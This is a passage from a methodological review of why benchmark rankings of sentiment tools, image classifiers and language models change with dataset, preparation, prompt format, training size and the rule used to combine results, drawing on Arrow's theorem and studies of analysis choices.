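From these results, Obaidi and colleagues built a questionnaire for people with unlabelled data. The user estimates how common each of the 13 features is, on a four-step scale, and enters the eight statistics. Each platform gets a point for every feature that falls in the same range as the user's estimate and for every statistic on which it is closest to the user's data. The questionnaire then recommends the best tool for the platform with the most points. If there is no clear match, it suggests SetFit and SentiStrength-SE.

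Nobody has yet validated the questionnaire in practice. Five of its 13 features fall in the lowest range on every platform, so they do not distinguish the platforms. The study also did not test whether the features predict which tool performs best. Gratitude clearly distinguishes Jira from code reviews, for example, but it may have no effect on the ranking.

### Language models and older tools

Language models can follow written instructions without training on labelled examples, so they should depend less on a particular word list or training set. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with older tools on 200 posts from each of two forums for people with lung conditions. Five experts labelled the posts.

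On the asthma forum, the GPT models were 82% to 87% accurate. BioBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, scored 48% to 61% depending on its training data, and the lexicon methods did slightly worse. On the other forum, the GPT models scored 83% to 86% and the older tools 57% to 72%. Llama 3.1 405B did best on both. The gap between the large language models and the older tools is too large to be due to chance, but 200 posts are too few to rank large language models that are a few points apart.

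However, the comparison was unequal. Li and colleagues gave the language models the experts' labelling rules, while BioBERT had learned from tweets, some of which an automatic tool had labelled. The test used forum posts, and nobody had fine-tuned either kind of model on those. The study shows that a language model with good instructions can beat a classifier trained on a different kind of text, but it doesn't show how a classifier trained on forum posts would have done.

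Other comparisons suggest that the order of language models and fine-tuned classifiers still changes from one dataset to another. Li and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3 did best on health-related tweets and another in which BERT beat a GPT model on tweets about HPV vaccines. Those models are older, but Piccolo and colleagues found the same pattern with current systems on ten emotion datasets. Either approach could win by a wide margin. Lexicon methods trail language models on both health forums, and only the size of the gap changes, but two forums are a small sample and both contain the same kind of text.

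### Testing "domain" as an explanation

Two datasets from different sources nearly always differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary, and may also differ in text length, labelling convention, class mix and writers. This makes it easy to attribute a reversal to domain when another difference may explain it. If domain, in the sense of platform, were the main cause, methods should compare similarly on datasets from the same platform, but they do not on the three Stack Overflow datasets that Obaidi and colleagues used.

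| Stack Overflow dataset | Neutral texts | SetFit, macro-F1 | SentiStrength-SE, macro-F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-library sentences | 79% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Posts labelled for emotion | 42% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Sentences about programming interfaces | 69% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The gap is small only on the posts with labels based on a theory of emotion. These posts also include far fewer neutral texts, so readers cannot separate the effects of labelling and class mix from this table. The platform is the same in all three rows, so it does not explain the smaller gap.

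Training data from the same platform is not always the best choice either. Obaidi, Holm and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the Stack Overflow posts labelled for emotion. Its accuracy was 0.85 after training on GitHub comments, but only 0.73 after training on the sentences about programming interfaces, which also come from Stack Overflow. The GitHub comments were labelled using the same theory of emotion as the test posts, and there are more of them than there are interface sentences.

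In the results of Novielli, Calefato and colleagues, SentiCR lost only three points on Jira when it was trained on GitHub instead, but 30 points on GitHub when it was trained on Jira instead. Distance between domains alone also fails to explain this difference, because the distance is the same in both directions. The GitHub dataset is larger and more balanced, and its annotators agreed more often, so the quality of the training data may matter as much as its source.

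Datasets with the same domain label can also differ in who wrote the texts. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, studied 1.7 million posts from a platform where users tag their own mood. Dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on posts by men. The effect was larger for some methods than others, so the mix of writers could affect a close comparison.

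A better explanation includes a specific difference and a testable prediction. Suppose a lexicon method trails a rival by five points on developer texts, and the proposed cause is the technical meaning of words such as "error" and "default". An evaluator can divide the test set into texts with and without these words. If a quarter of the texts contain them, and the method trails by 20 points on those and ties on the rest, the words account for the whole gap, because 0.25 × 20 = 5. If it trails by five points on both parts, the cause must be something else.

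For a supervised classifier, the evaluator can change the training data and keep the test texts the same, as Novielli, Calefato and colleagues did. If the training sets also had the same size, class mix and labelling convention, that would rule out the main explanations for a change in score other than a difference in language.

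## Checking how each method was prepared and run

A method's rank also depends on how its developers trained it and how the evaluators ran it. In image classification, researchers have compared methods with nearly equal preparation, and the rankings changed surprisingly little.

### Image classifiers that kept their order

Researchers developed many neural network architectures (designs) for ImageNet, which guided much of the progress in image classification during the 2010s. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tests whether another dataset would have favoured the same architectures. Its dataset has as many classes and training images as ImageNet but was made as different as possible in other ways. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web.

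To build ImageNot, researchers first listed the nouns in the captions and removed those that are ImageNet classes, have too few images or are likely to bring up unsuitable content. They then used a language model to pick the 1,000 nouns whose dictionary definitions best matched the captions of their images. No person checked the labels, so they are much noisier than ImageNet's. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot's classes are an arbitrary mix that includes "cleats" and "batter". A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

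Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones such as EfficientNet V2. They knew which order to expect and could have kept tuning until it appeared, so they set rules in advance. They started each architecture with its ImageNet settings, gave each the same tuning budget, and changed the settings only if a model failed to train.

The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%, but EfficientNet V2 was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. The perfect match was probably partly luck, because a few of the architectures are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained each of the nine three times on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, the error bars overlapped for most of the best architectures.

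In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) kept the trained classifiers and changed only the test images. They made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the classifiers' order hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-best came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, so chance could explain the change.

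Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the order. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. More skill always means higher accuracy, so changing the difficulty cannot reverse two classifiers. Suppose that all the images in a test set are equally difficult (σ = 0), and that two classifiers have skills of 1.5 and 1. If the difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, their accuracies fall from 93% and 84% to 84% and 69%. The weaker classifier loses more, as it did on the real test sets. In this model, methods differ in strength and datasets in difficulty, but there is no method-by-dataset interaction. Recht and colleagues offer it as an illustration and do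 not claim that it is the true explanation.

### Where the image results stop holding

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how general this pattern is with more than 3,000 trained models. It compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from a different source or period. With the accuracies rescaled by the inverse of Φ (the standard normal cumulative distribution function), a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more images moved it along the line but not away from it.

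The line predicted accuracy much less well for models that detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the original hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the spread. On wildlife photos from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photos. Earlier training can therefore make two models with equal accuracy on photos from familiar cameras differ in accuracy on photos from new ones, and it can reverse a small lead.

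The relationship can even be negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several cases in which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. In such cases, researchers who keep only the models that score best on familiar data will miss the best ones for new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to produce a negative correlation. These results show that the linear relationship doesn't always hold, but they don't establish how often it fails.

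ImageNet rankings are also less useful for images that do not come from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six datasets that experts collected for practical purposes, and tuned the settings extensively. The table covers only models with an ImageNet accuracy above 70%. The last column shows how many points the score on the new dataset (0 to 100) rose for each additional point of ImageNet accuracy.

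| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the models were more than 98% accurate on the satellite images, which left little to gain. There was still room for improvement on eye disease, so that result needs a different explanation. With more training data, larger images and more varied copies of the images, three architectures had weighted kappa scores between 0.890 and 0.896 in an online competition. One of the three, Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 when the competition's winners trained it. Preparation therefore made a difference of 0.031 for one architecture, about five times the gap between the best and worst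 of the three. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier medical-imaging studies that found limited gains from newer models with higher ImageNet accuracy.

ImageNot does not contradict these results. Its classes are unlike ImageNet's, but its images come from the web, as ImageNet's do, and it has about a million training images. Fang and colleagues' datasets have fewer than 50,000 each, and their models were pretrained on ImageNet. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

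### How language models get unequal practice

The architectures in the ImageNot study all learned from the same images, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. Some of these collections contain far more material resembling a particular benchmark than others do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It can happen even if no test questions end up in the training data. A model's makers might add exam-style questions to the training text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mix of texts that gives the best benchmark scores.

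To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, meaning models without additional training to follow instructions. They used the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU and a set of mathematics word problems called GSM8K. For each test, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and α is the rate at which it rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

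The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the lead to half a point on each test, which is not significant.

Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not remove every difference between models. The team also gave some of the older models extra practice, which put them about 9 and 22 points ahead of untouched copies of the same models. Fine-tuning both groups further removed these leads. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an advantage that comes from practice, although it might also remove some real differences in ability.

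Changing the format of the questions gave clearer evidence. On ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, evaluators usually don't show the model the answer options. They calculate the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question and take the most likely one as its answer. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the team listed the options and had the models pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats. The lead therefore seems to come mostly from more training on multiple-choice questions.

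### Giving every model the same training

If unequal practice causes reversals, equal practice should make rankings more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They first scored each model as released. Then they fine-tuned it separately on each benchmark's training set, using up to 50,000 examples, and scored it on that benchmark's test set. For each fine-tuning, they made five passes through the examples at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, leaving 1,464 fine-tuned models.

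Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that reverse fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest outlier had been NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement was also higher among benchmarks on the same subject:

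| Type of benchmark | Benchmarks | Mean tau, as released | Mean tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common sense | 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Natural science | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

A reversal that looks like an effect of subject matter may come from preparation instead. The average tau between the language-understanding and question-answering rankings was only 0.37 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning it was 0.76, about the same as within language understanding, so most of the disagreement had come from preparation rather than from the two types of test requiring different abilities.

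The new average of 0.76 may overstate agreement across benchmarks in general. The team left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, and rankings on those may agree less. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models of such different sizes rarely change places, so agreement would probably be lower within a shortlist of similar models.

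Fine-tuning could also have created the shared order. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the original models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any model's training data. For base models, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so much of the order existed before fine-tuning. For models also trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51. The team expected the lower value, because such training tends to raise benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting general text.

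### One main factor behind the scores

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a simpler pattern in the table of 61 models by 24 benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which first finds the single set of model strengths that best reproduces all the scores:

score ≈ benchmark average + benchmark weight × model strength.

If all the weights are positive, this formula puts the models in the same order on every benchmark. It explained 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. A second factor, fitted to the remaining variation, explained 13% before fine-tuning and 7% afterwards. Some of the models' apparent strengths on particular benchmarks may therefore have come from differences in task-specific training.

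Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher on the main factor, but this does not show that all differences between language models come down to one ability. The models' training compute differs by a factor of thousands, so scale alone would produce a large common factor. The 14% of variation that remains after fine-tuning also includes differences large enough to reverse the ranking of similar models.

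Train-before-test requires a suitable training set, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

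One version of the method needs only one labelled example. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In the first stage, the model practises on the labelled example and learns the format of the task. In the second, it answers each benchmark question several times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one, so this stage does not use the real answers. Using a different labelled example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point.

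This training made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, much more similar. It also nearly removed the average 27-point lead that several specially trained reasoning models had over their shared base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That lead comes from scores published in different papers, so different test settings may explain part of it. A model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage, so this training does not make all models equal.

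One risk is that the models practise on the same questions later used to score them. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, the models scored almost as well on the other half, so most of the improvement carried over to new questions. The method can also fail if a model is too weak at a task to give meaningful answers, because its most common answer is then a poor guide.

### Models as released and models after training

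Train-before-test measures how well a model does after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Suppose model A scores 72 as released and 78 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 66 as released and 83 after fine-tuning. Someone who will use the model unchanged should choose A, and someone with enough labelled data to fine-tune it should choose B. Both rankings are correct, and averaging them would help neither user. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang likewise recommends the ordinary ranking for people who need a model that works immediately and the train-before-test ranking for people who plan to fine-tune.

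Zhang and colleagues give three reasons not to rely only on the benchmark closest to one's own task: benchmarks for the same skill disagree, no benchmark matches an application perfectly, and people often adapt models before using them. The first two are good reasons for caution, but the third does not apply to someone who uses a model as released. That user still needs the ordinary ranking, even if it is less stable. Some companies also make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models, so those customers may not benefit from a model's potential.

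Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude, and the runners who did so were faster in Mexico City. Similarly, a model with more practice at multiple-choice questions really is better at answering them, which matters to a user whose task has that form. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the model knows more.

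The same distinction applies to sentiment tools. SentiBench's ranking is most useful to someone with no labelled texts, while the same-platform results of Novielli, Calefato and colleagues are more relevant to someone who can label a few thousand messages. A lexicon method can reasonably come first in SentiBench's ranking without coming first in the same-platform results.

### How the amount of training data changes the winner

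Two methods can also swap ranks as the amount of training data increases. A supervised classifier usually improves with more examples while a lexicon method's score stays the same, so a classifier that starts lower may overtake it. This could be why SentiStrength-SE beat BERT on the smallest GitHub dataset but not on the largest, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of training examples. They compared methods that predict a number and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. One of them, Monte Carlo Dropout, makes many predictions with a single network, switching off random parts of it each time, and uses the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty. Another, Deep Ensembles, trains several networks from different random starts and combines their predictions.

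For each training size, the team drew 50 random training sets and scored the methods on a fixed test set. The scores measure how well the whole predicted range of values fits the true value. From these, the team estimated the probability that Monte Carlo Dropout is better on average. A value near 1 favours Monte Carlo Dropout, a value near 0 favours Deep Ensembles, and a dash means the dataset is too small for that training size.

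| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Yacht | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Artificial data | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

On Energy, a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, Monte Carlo Dropout is almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the artificial data, it goes from worse with 30 examples to better with 50. The order does not change on the robot-arm and yacht data, and the evidence on concrete strength is mostly inconclusive. No single number of examples separates reliable comparisons from unreliable ones.

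Even when the probability that one method is better on average is near 1, the difference can be small. On the artificial data with 50 examples, Zhan and colleagues are virtually certain that Monte Carlo Dropout is better on average, but it would win in only about 72% of new experiments. They tested only small networks that predict a number, so they leave open whether the same happens with classifiers or larger networks.

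These reversals are compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their result concerns the accuracy of trained models on two test sets, and more training data usually improved a model's accuracy on both. The result does not imply that two methods improve at the same rate as they get more data.

### Prompts and scoring methods

Even with fixed models and questions, the evaluator has to decide how to present the questions and read the answers. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 language models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of settings. In 24 of them, the model wrote its answer. These 24 combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, which differed in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or digits. In the other two, the evaluator chose the option to which the model assigned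 the highest probability, adjusted for the option's length. All of these choices are common in published evaluations.

Parupudi took the combination of written answers, letter labels and the original order of options as the reference. Rankings under the other combinations had an average tau of 0.42 with the reference ranking, so about 29% of model pairs switched order on average. The lowest tau was −0.09. Four models came first under at least one combination, but two of them did so only once, one by a single question and the other by three.

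The other two winners had much clearer leads. Gemma4-31b came first in 16 combinations, with a median lead of about 180 questions, and qwen3-14b in eight, with a median lead of about 100. Changing the labels from letters to digits moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b, whatever the order of the options. Sampling error cannot explain this switch, because the questions were identical and the models' outputs involved no randomness.

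The scoring method had the largest effect. Gemma4-31b, first under the reference settings, fell to ninth and tenth place when the evaluator used the likelihood of each option, while Mixtral-8x7b rose from 11th to the top two. To compare scoring with order and prompt format, Parupudi counted the questions a model got right under every version of one, with the other two fixed. On average, models got 60% of the questions right under all six orders, 40% under all four prompt formats and 31% under all three scoring variants. Scoring had the lowest figure even though it had the fewest variants, and so the fewest chances to change an answer.

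Parupudi goes further and argues that the data do not support the order of neighbouring models. Neighbours are practically tied when compared only on questions that both answer consistently under all 26 settings. But this very strict filter leaves between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 questions for each pair, and a question can separate the models only if one always gets it right and the other always gets it wrong. Two models of similar strength will rarely differ so completely, so the ties are weak evidence, and the changes in first place are more convincing.

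The study also does not separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program could not read. Some of the effect of using digits may come from correct answers written in an unexpected form. This would matter for an automatic system that needs a fixed format, but hardly for a person reading the answers. The results cover only multiple-choice questions and openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. Someone who needs written answers can ignore the two likelihood-based settings but must still choose between letters and digits, and that choice alone can change the winner.

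## Combining several datasets into one ranking

A leaderboard that covers several datasets needs a rule for combining the results. Most leaderboards average the scores, average the ranks or count pairwise wins. These rules can put different methods first even when every score is correct.

### Scores, ranks and pairwise wins

Here are invented scores for two methods on three datasets:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean score | Mean rank | Datasets won |
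|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 76 | 40 | 66 | 1.33 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 74 | 50 | 68 | 1.67 | 1 |

B has the higher mean score because its 10-point lead on the third dataset outweighs A's two leads of 2 points. Averaging gives the most influence to datasets with widely spread scores. That is reasonable if a point is worth the same on every dataset, but the spread often depends on the scoring scale. In some Atari video games, for example, AI agents score orders of magnitude higher than people. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) notes that a few such games dominate the mean, which is why many researchers report the median instead.

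A has the better mean rank, but mean rank doesn't reflect the size of each lead. B could win the third dataset by 1 point or by 40, and the mean ranks would be the same. A lead of a tenth of a point, which could easily be due to chance, also counts as a full place. As one remedy, Dehghani and colleagues mention sorting accuracies into bins one percentage point wide and giving all methods in a bin the same rank.

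There are two common ways to count pairwise wins. The mean win rate is the share of rivals that a method beats, averaged over the datasets. Without ties, it gives the same order as the mean rank, because a method that ranks r-th of m beats m − r of its m − 1 rivals. Pairwise majority compares two methods at a time and puts the one that wins on more datasets ahead. Each result depends only on the two methods compared, but the results can form a cycle. If three datasets rank the methods A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

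The rules also disagree on real data. Umigon beats VADER on the SemEval tweets and the third set of random tweets, but VADER leads by 18 points on the New York Times editorials, which gives it the higher mean score across the three datasets, 53.0 to 51.1. When methods are further apart, the rule may not matter. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight language models by how well they build data dashboards, and three rules gave the same order. This is a fairly weak test, since all three rules used the same pairwise judgements.

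Stanford CRFM's testing framework, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different scales, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 version switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are in the table and can change with tiny differences in score.

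Switching to mean scores has a drawback, because large gains on a few datasets can raise the mean a lot. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 57 subjects in MMLU a model would need perfect scores on to come first overall. The median model would need 16 if models were ranked by mean score and 44.5 if they were ranked by mean win rate.

### How a third method changes the order of two others

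Adding a method to a comparison can reverse the order of two others by mean rank, even if their scores don't change. Suppose A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. A third method, C, then joins the table, coming last on the first three datasets and between B and A on the other two. A's mean rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, which puts B ahead.

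| | Rank on datasets 1–3 | Rank on datasets 4–5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, without C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, with C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, with C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now has the better average rank, 1.6 to A's 1.8, although neither method's scores have changed. On the last two datasets, C ranks between B and A, so A is now two places behind B there instead of one.

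In SentiBench's three-class task, VADER has a mean rank of 4.00 and Umigon 5.77. Umigon came first on six of the 13 datasets, so it beat VADER on at least those six. If these were the only two tools, VADER would lead by at most 0.08 places, and a seventh win would put Umigon ahead. Nearly all of VADER's 1.77-place lead therefore comes from other tools that rank between the two on datasets where Umigon does badly. The number of tools in between roughly indicates how badly Umigon does, but it also depends on which tools the study included.

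Researchers can create such a lead by accident when they test several versions of their own method, as *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes. Suppose an existing method beats a new one on three of five datasets, giving it a mean rank of 1.4 against 1.6. The researchers then add three weaker versions of the new method, which beat the existing method only on the two datasets where the new one does. The existing method now comes fifth on those two datasets, so its mean rank worsens to 2.6, while the new method's stays at 1.6. SentiBench could have a mild form of this problem, because nine of its tools share VADER's grammar rules and may do well on the same datasets.

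Significance tests on mean ranks, which often follow a Friedman test, have the same weakness. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on 54 datasets, repeating the test with each of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers in the table. The difference was significant with seven of the ten pairs. They recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the differences between the two methods' scores. It gave a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of the other classifiers.

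### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating methods as candidates and datasets as voters. It covers any rule that uses only the ranking on each dataset. With at least three methods and three datasets, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

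- The rule works for every possible set of rankings, however much the datasets disagree.
- It always produces one consistent ranking. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If A beats B on every dataset, A is above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each dataset. Adding or removing other methods cannot change it.
- No single dataset determines the overall order by itself, whatever the results on the others.

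Averaging ranks violates the fourth condition, as the example with C shows. Pairwise majority violates the second because it can produce cycles. Using the ranking from one dataset and ignoring the rest violates the last.

The theorem means that every rule fails for some possible results, but a rule may still work well for the results in a particular table. For example, cycles cannot occur if the methods can be arranged along a line, such as from small to large, so that each dataset has one best method and the methods on each side of it do worse the further away they are.

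*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often cycles occur in practice, using measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length, rather than datasets, as the voters. In 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, at least one set of models and measures produced a cycle. But across all the combinations tested, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy, the ranking was consistent every time.

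If there is a cycle, they suggest first checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, an evaluator can report an unranked shortlist: the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

### What averaging scores does and does not solve

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of each lead as well as the order of the methods. Adding C to the table cannot change the mean score of A or B unless the evaluator first rescales the scores on each dataset by the best and worst in the table. In that case, a new method can change the scale, and therefore the means of A and B.

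Averaging scores assumes that points on different datasets are comparable. Zhang and Hardt point out that one dataset can dominate the average, and that the average rises more with progress on datasets where gains are easy. Even if all the scores are accuracies from 0 to 100, going from 50 to 55 may be much easier on one dataset than on another.

To study how much this matters, Zhang and Hardt defined two measures. The first, diversity, is 1 minus Kendall's W, so it is higher when the datasets rank the methods more differently. SentiBench's diversity is about a third on both tasks.

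The second measure, sensitivity, is the most that Zhang and Hardt could alter the overall ranking by making changes they consider irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of randomizing some of the labels in each dataset. This brings the methods' scores closer together but, on average, leaves their order on that dataset the same. In the first example of this section, randomizing 80% of the labels in the third dataset would cut B's lead there from 10 points to 2 and put A ahead overall. For benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then added whichever of the other models changed that order most.

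The study tested seven benchmarks that average scores, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU for language and VTAB for images. The other 11 use win rates and cover code, language models and image generators. The table shows three of the seven that average scores. The last column gives the largest change in any model's rank, as a share of the largest possible change.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest change in rank |
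|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The second correlation may be weaker because some scores were missing and had to be estimated. In more than half the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the possible distance.

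Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If all the datasets rank the methods in the same order, changing how much each dataset counts cannot alter the combined ranking. The more the datasets disagree, the more such a change can alter it. The sensitivity figures are also worst cases that Zhang and Hardt searched for.

It is also debatable whether the label changes are irrelevant. Randomizing a share of a dataset's labels has the same effect on the average as giving the dataset less weight, and the search could reduce that weight to 1% or less of the original, which nearly removes the dataset. The result still shows how much an overall ranking can depend on the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, and they may not match a particular user's needs.

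### How the choice of datasets changes the leader

Leaving a dataset out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues examined the effect on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible selection of four tasks. The 70 selections produced six different leaders and almost 60 different top threes.

A benchmark's makers could reasonably have chosen many of these selections of datasets, so a model's first place may depend on which one they chose. Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery. But many of the models are variants of the same architecture, and the analysis does not separate real differences from chance variation, which could explain some of the rank changes among close competitors.

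The choice of tasks matters less for weak models. In a smaller comparison of architectures, three models did not reach the top five under any of the task selections the paper lists.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Evaluators also choose how to measure performance, what to do when a method fails and how to combine the results. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, tested how much these choices matter. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods that predict cancer patients' survival from genetic and other data, using 18 datasets. They considered four choices:

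| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or the half with high or low values of one of four characteristics, such as the number of patients (9 options) |
| Performance measure | One that covers the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, or one that covers only the order of patients by risk (2) |
| Results missing because a method failed | Four ways of filling them in (4) |
| Combining the datasets | Mean score, median score, mean rank or number of first places (4) |

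This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each of which a researcher could defend. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others came second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, came third in its best combination. Ten of the 13 methods came last or tied for last in at least one combination.

The choice of performance measure and datasets affected the ranking most. The treatment of missing results and the rule for combining datasets usually mattered less, but replacing the mean with the median had the largest effect of any single change. The ranking was more stable with the measure based only on the order of patients.

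Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. For each of the 13 methods, they went through the four choices one at a time and kept whichever option gave that method the best rank. Eight methods reached their best rank from all 288 combinations, and 11 of the 13 needed no more than two changes to the original analysis.

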